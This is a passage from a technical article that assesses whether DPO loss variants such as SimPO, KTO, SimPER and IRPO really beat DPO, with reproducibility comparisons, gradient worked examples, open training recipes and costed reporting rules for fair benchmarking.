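Li compares the results for DPO variants with a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues found that most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the original.

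Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) reached a similar conclusion about metric learning, which trains a model to place similar items, such as photos of the same bird species, close together. Metric learning is the nearest parallel to DPO variants because most of its papers proposed new loss functions. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, they used the same network for every loss and tuned on data separate from the test set, and found only marginal gains over losses more than a decade old. They also criticized choosing models by their test scores.

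The clearest warning about seeds comes from reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average results differed enough to look like they came from different algorithms.

Comparisons of DPO variants usually use a language model as the judge, so a gain can also come from longer answers, a format the judge prefers or a change of judge. These fields largely avoided that problem.

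### What the variants do offer

KTO can learn from unpaired data, such as a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down records. The head-to-head studies described above trained KTO on preference pairs, where this ability gives no advantage, so a low rank in those tables is not a reason to avoid using KTO on unpaired data.

Dropping the reference model also saves time for developers who already know good settings. Jang and colleagues measured 1.5 hours for a SimPO run and 2.0 hours for a DPO run on the same 16 chips.

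Some theoretical arguments for variants identify real weaknesses in DPO and make testable predictions. The SimPER paper gives a good example, whether or not its chat scores reproduce. SimPER's loss for a pair is $-p_w + p_l$, with $p = e^{\ell/n}$ as above. The slope of $e^a$ is $e^a$, so the loss pushes up the chosen answer's average log-probability with weight $p_w$ and pushes down the rejected answer's with weight $p_l$. Suppose training has left the chosen answer at −0.9 per token and driven the rejected one to −3.

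| Loss | Upward push on the chosen answer | Downward push on the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| SimPER | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| SimPO (β = 2, γ = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

SimPER keeps raising the probability of the chosen answer after it has nearly stopped lowering that of the rejected one, whereas SimPO always does both with equal strength. Chosen and rejected answers often share tokens, so strongly suppressing the rejected answer can also make the chosen one less likely. The SimPER paper suggests that this hurts performance on math, where the chosen answer is often simply the correct solution.

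The math results partly support this. On Llama-3-Base, SimPER scored 51.0 on GSM8K, against 38.7 for DPO and 31.5 for SimPO. On Mistral-Base, it scored 33.0, above DPO and SimPO but below KTO's 38.5. Software checks these answers, so judge bias can't affect the scores. However, the identical scores elsewhere in the same table are a reason for caution.

SimPER's loss has no hyperparameters, which is also useful even if its best result is no better than DPO's. Tuning SimPER takes four runs, one for each learning rate, while the SimPO grid in the IRPO paper takes 72. A developer with compute for only four runs might reasonably accept a slightly lower best score.

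### Losses in open training recipes

The losses developers choose for full model releases show which methods they trust, though not necessarily which would win a fair comparison. Of the recent releases on Lambert's list, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used DPO on reasoning traces after SFT. LFM2 used length-normalized DPO on data partly generated by the model during training, followed by a final stage of reinforcement learning. According to the *AlphaPO* paper, SimPO's length normalization inspired changes in Tülu, a series of open post-training recipes whose third version appeared in 2024.

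Lambert, the first author of the Tülu 3 report, gives no scores for these choices in his lecture. The comparisons he describes are mostly about data. Work on Tülu 3 found that including some answers from the model being trained helps. Olmo 3's training followed the idea, from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, that the gap in quality between the two answers in a pair matters more than which models wrote them. The chosen answer might come from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also compared losses, and SimPO scored a point lower than DPO on average.

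The recipes are weak evidence about variants in general, because a team under time pressure will keep a loss that works and use its compute on data, where it expects larger gains. That is sensible, but it leaves most variants untested at that scale.

Lambert also thinks the DPO family has a limited role, because it leads to a good model but not the best one, and most large laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. He finds that DPO helps most in recipes that learn from the outputs of many different teacher models, as Olmo's does. If he is right, a difference of a few points between two DPO variants matters mainly to smaller teams that lack the resources for reinforcement learning, and these teams are also the least able to run a large grid.

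### Reporting rules and what they cost

Researchers could remove most of the false gains with a few rules, most of which need no extra training. The GPU-hours below are for testing one variant that trains as fast as SimPO against DPO on an 8B model. They are based on Jang and colleagues' run times of 32 GPU-hours for DPO and 24 for SimPO.

| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Give both losses the same number of configurations, including learning rates | 672 GPU-hours for 12 each |
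| Choose the settings on different prompts from those behind the reported score | No training, only more verdicts from the judge |
| Retrain both winners with five new seeds and report the average and the spread | 280 GPU-hours |
| Score every baseline in the same pipeline, including models from other teams | No training, 805 verdicts per model on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Publish the score of every configuration | Nothing |
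| Name the main metric in advance, and add one test of another skill | Evaluation only |

Researchers who already run both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard could follow the second rule without running another benchmark, by tuning on one and reporting the other. This would not remove judge biases that affect both benchmarks. The test of another skill matters because settings that work well for chat can make a model worse at other tasks. In the IRPO paper, DPO, SimPO, α-DPO and both versions of IRPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, from 78.1 to between 51.2 and 56.6.

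The run that won the search should not count as one of the new seeds, because its score is partly luck. The table shows the lead needed for significance at the 95 per cent level when a loss's scores vary by 1.5 points from run to run.

| New seeds per loss | Lead needed (points) | GPU-hours for both losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 168 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 280 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 560 |

Following the full set of rules takes about 950 GPU-hours of training. In the IRPO paper's setup, SimPO's grid alone would take 1,728, including the search over learning rates. The paper's compute table leaves out that search and so gives a quarter of that figure. Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 86,000 GPU-hours on their full grids with a 14B model, about 90 times what the rules require. Stopping the weaker configurations after 30 per cent of training, as the Qwen3 study suggests, would cut the hyperparameter search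 by about half. The researchers tested this only on DPO, so it might mislead for losses with which models learn at a different pace.

Until papers follow such rules, readers can make a rough correction themselves by subtracting the part of a gain that unequal tuning would produce, then checking whether the rest exceeds 4.2 points. That threshold is two standard errors of the difference between two single runs, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. For example, the length-normalized version of IRPO leads DPO on LC win rate by 2.3, 5.7, 2.7 and 2.6 points in its four set-ups. Jang and colleagues tried 24 configurations across the two versions of IRPO, against 12 for DPO, which would produce a gain of about half a point. After subtracting that, only the 5.7-point lead, on Llama-3-Instruct with the ArmoRM pairs, still exceeds 4.2 points.
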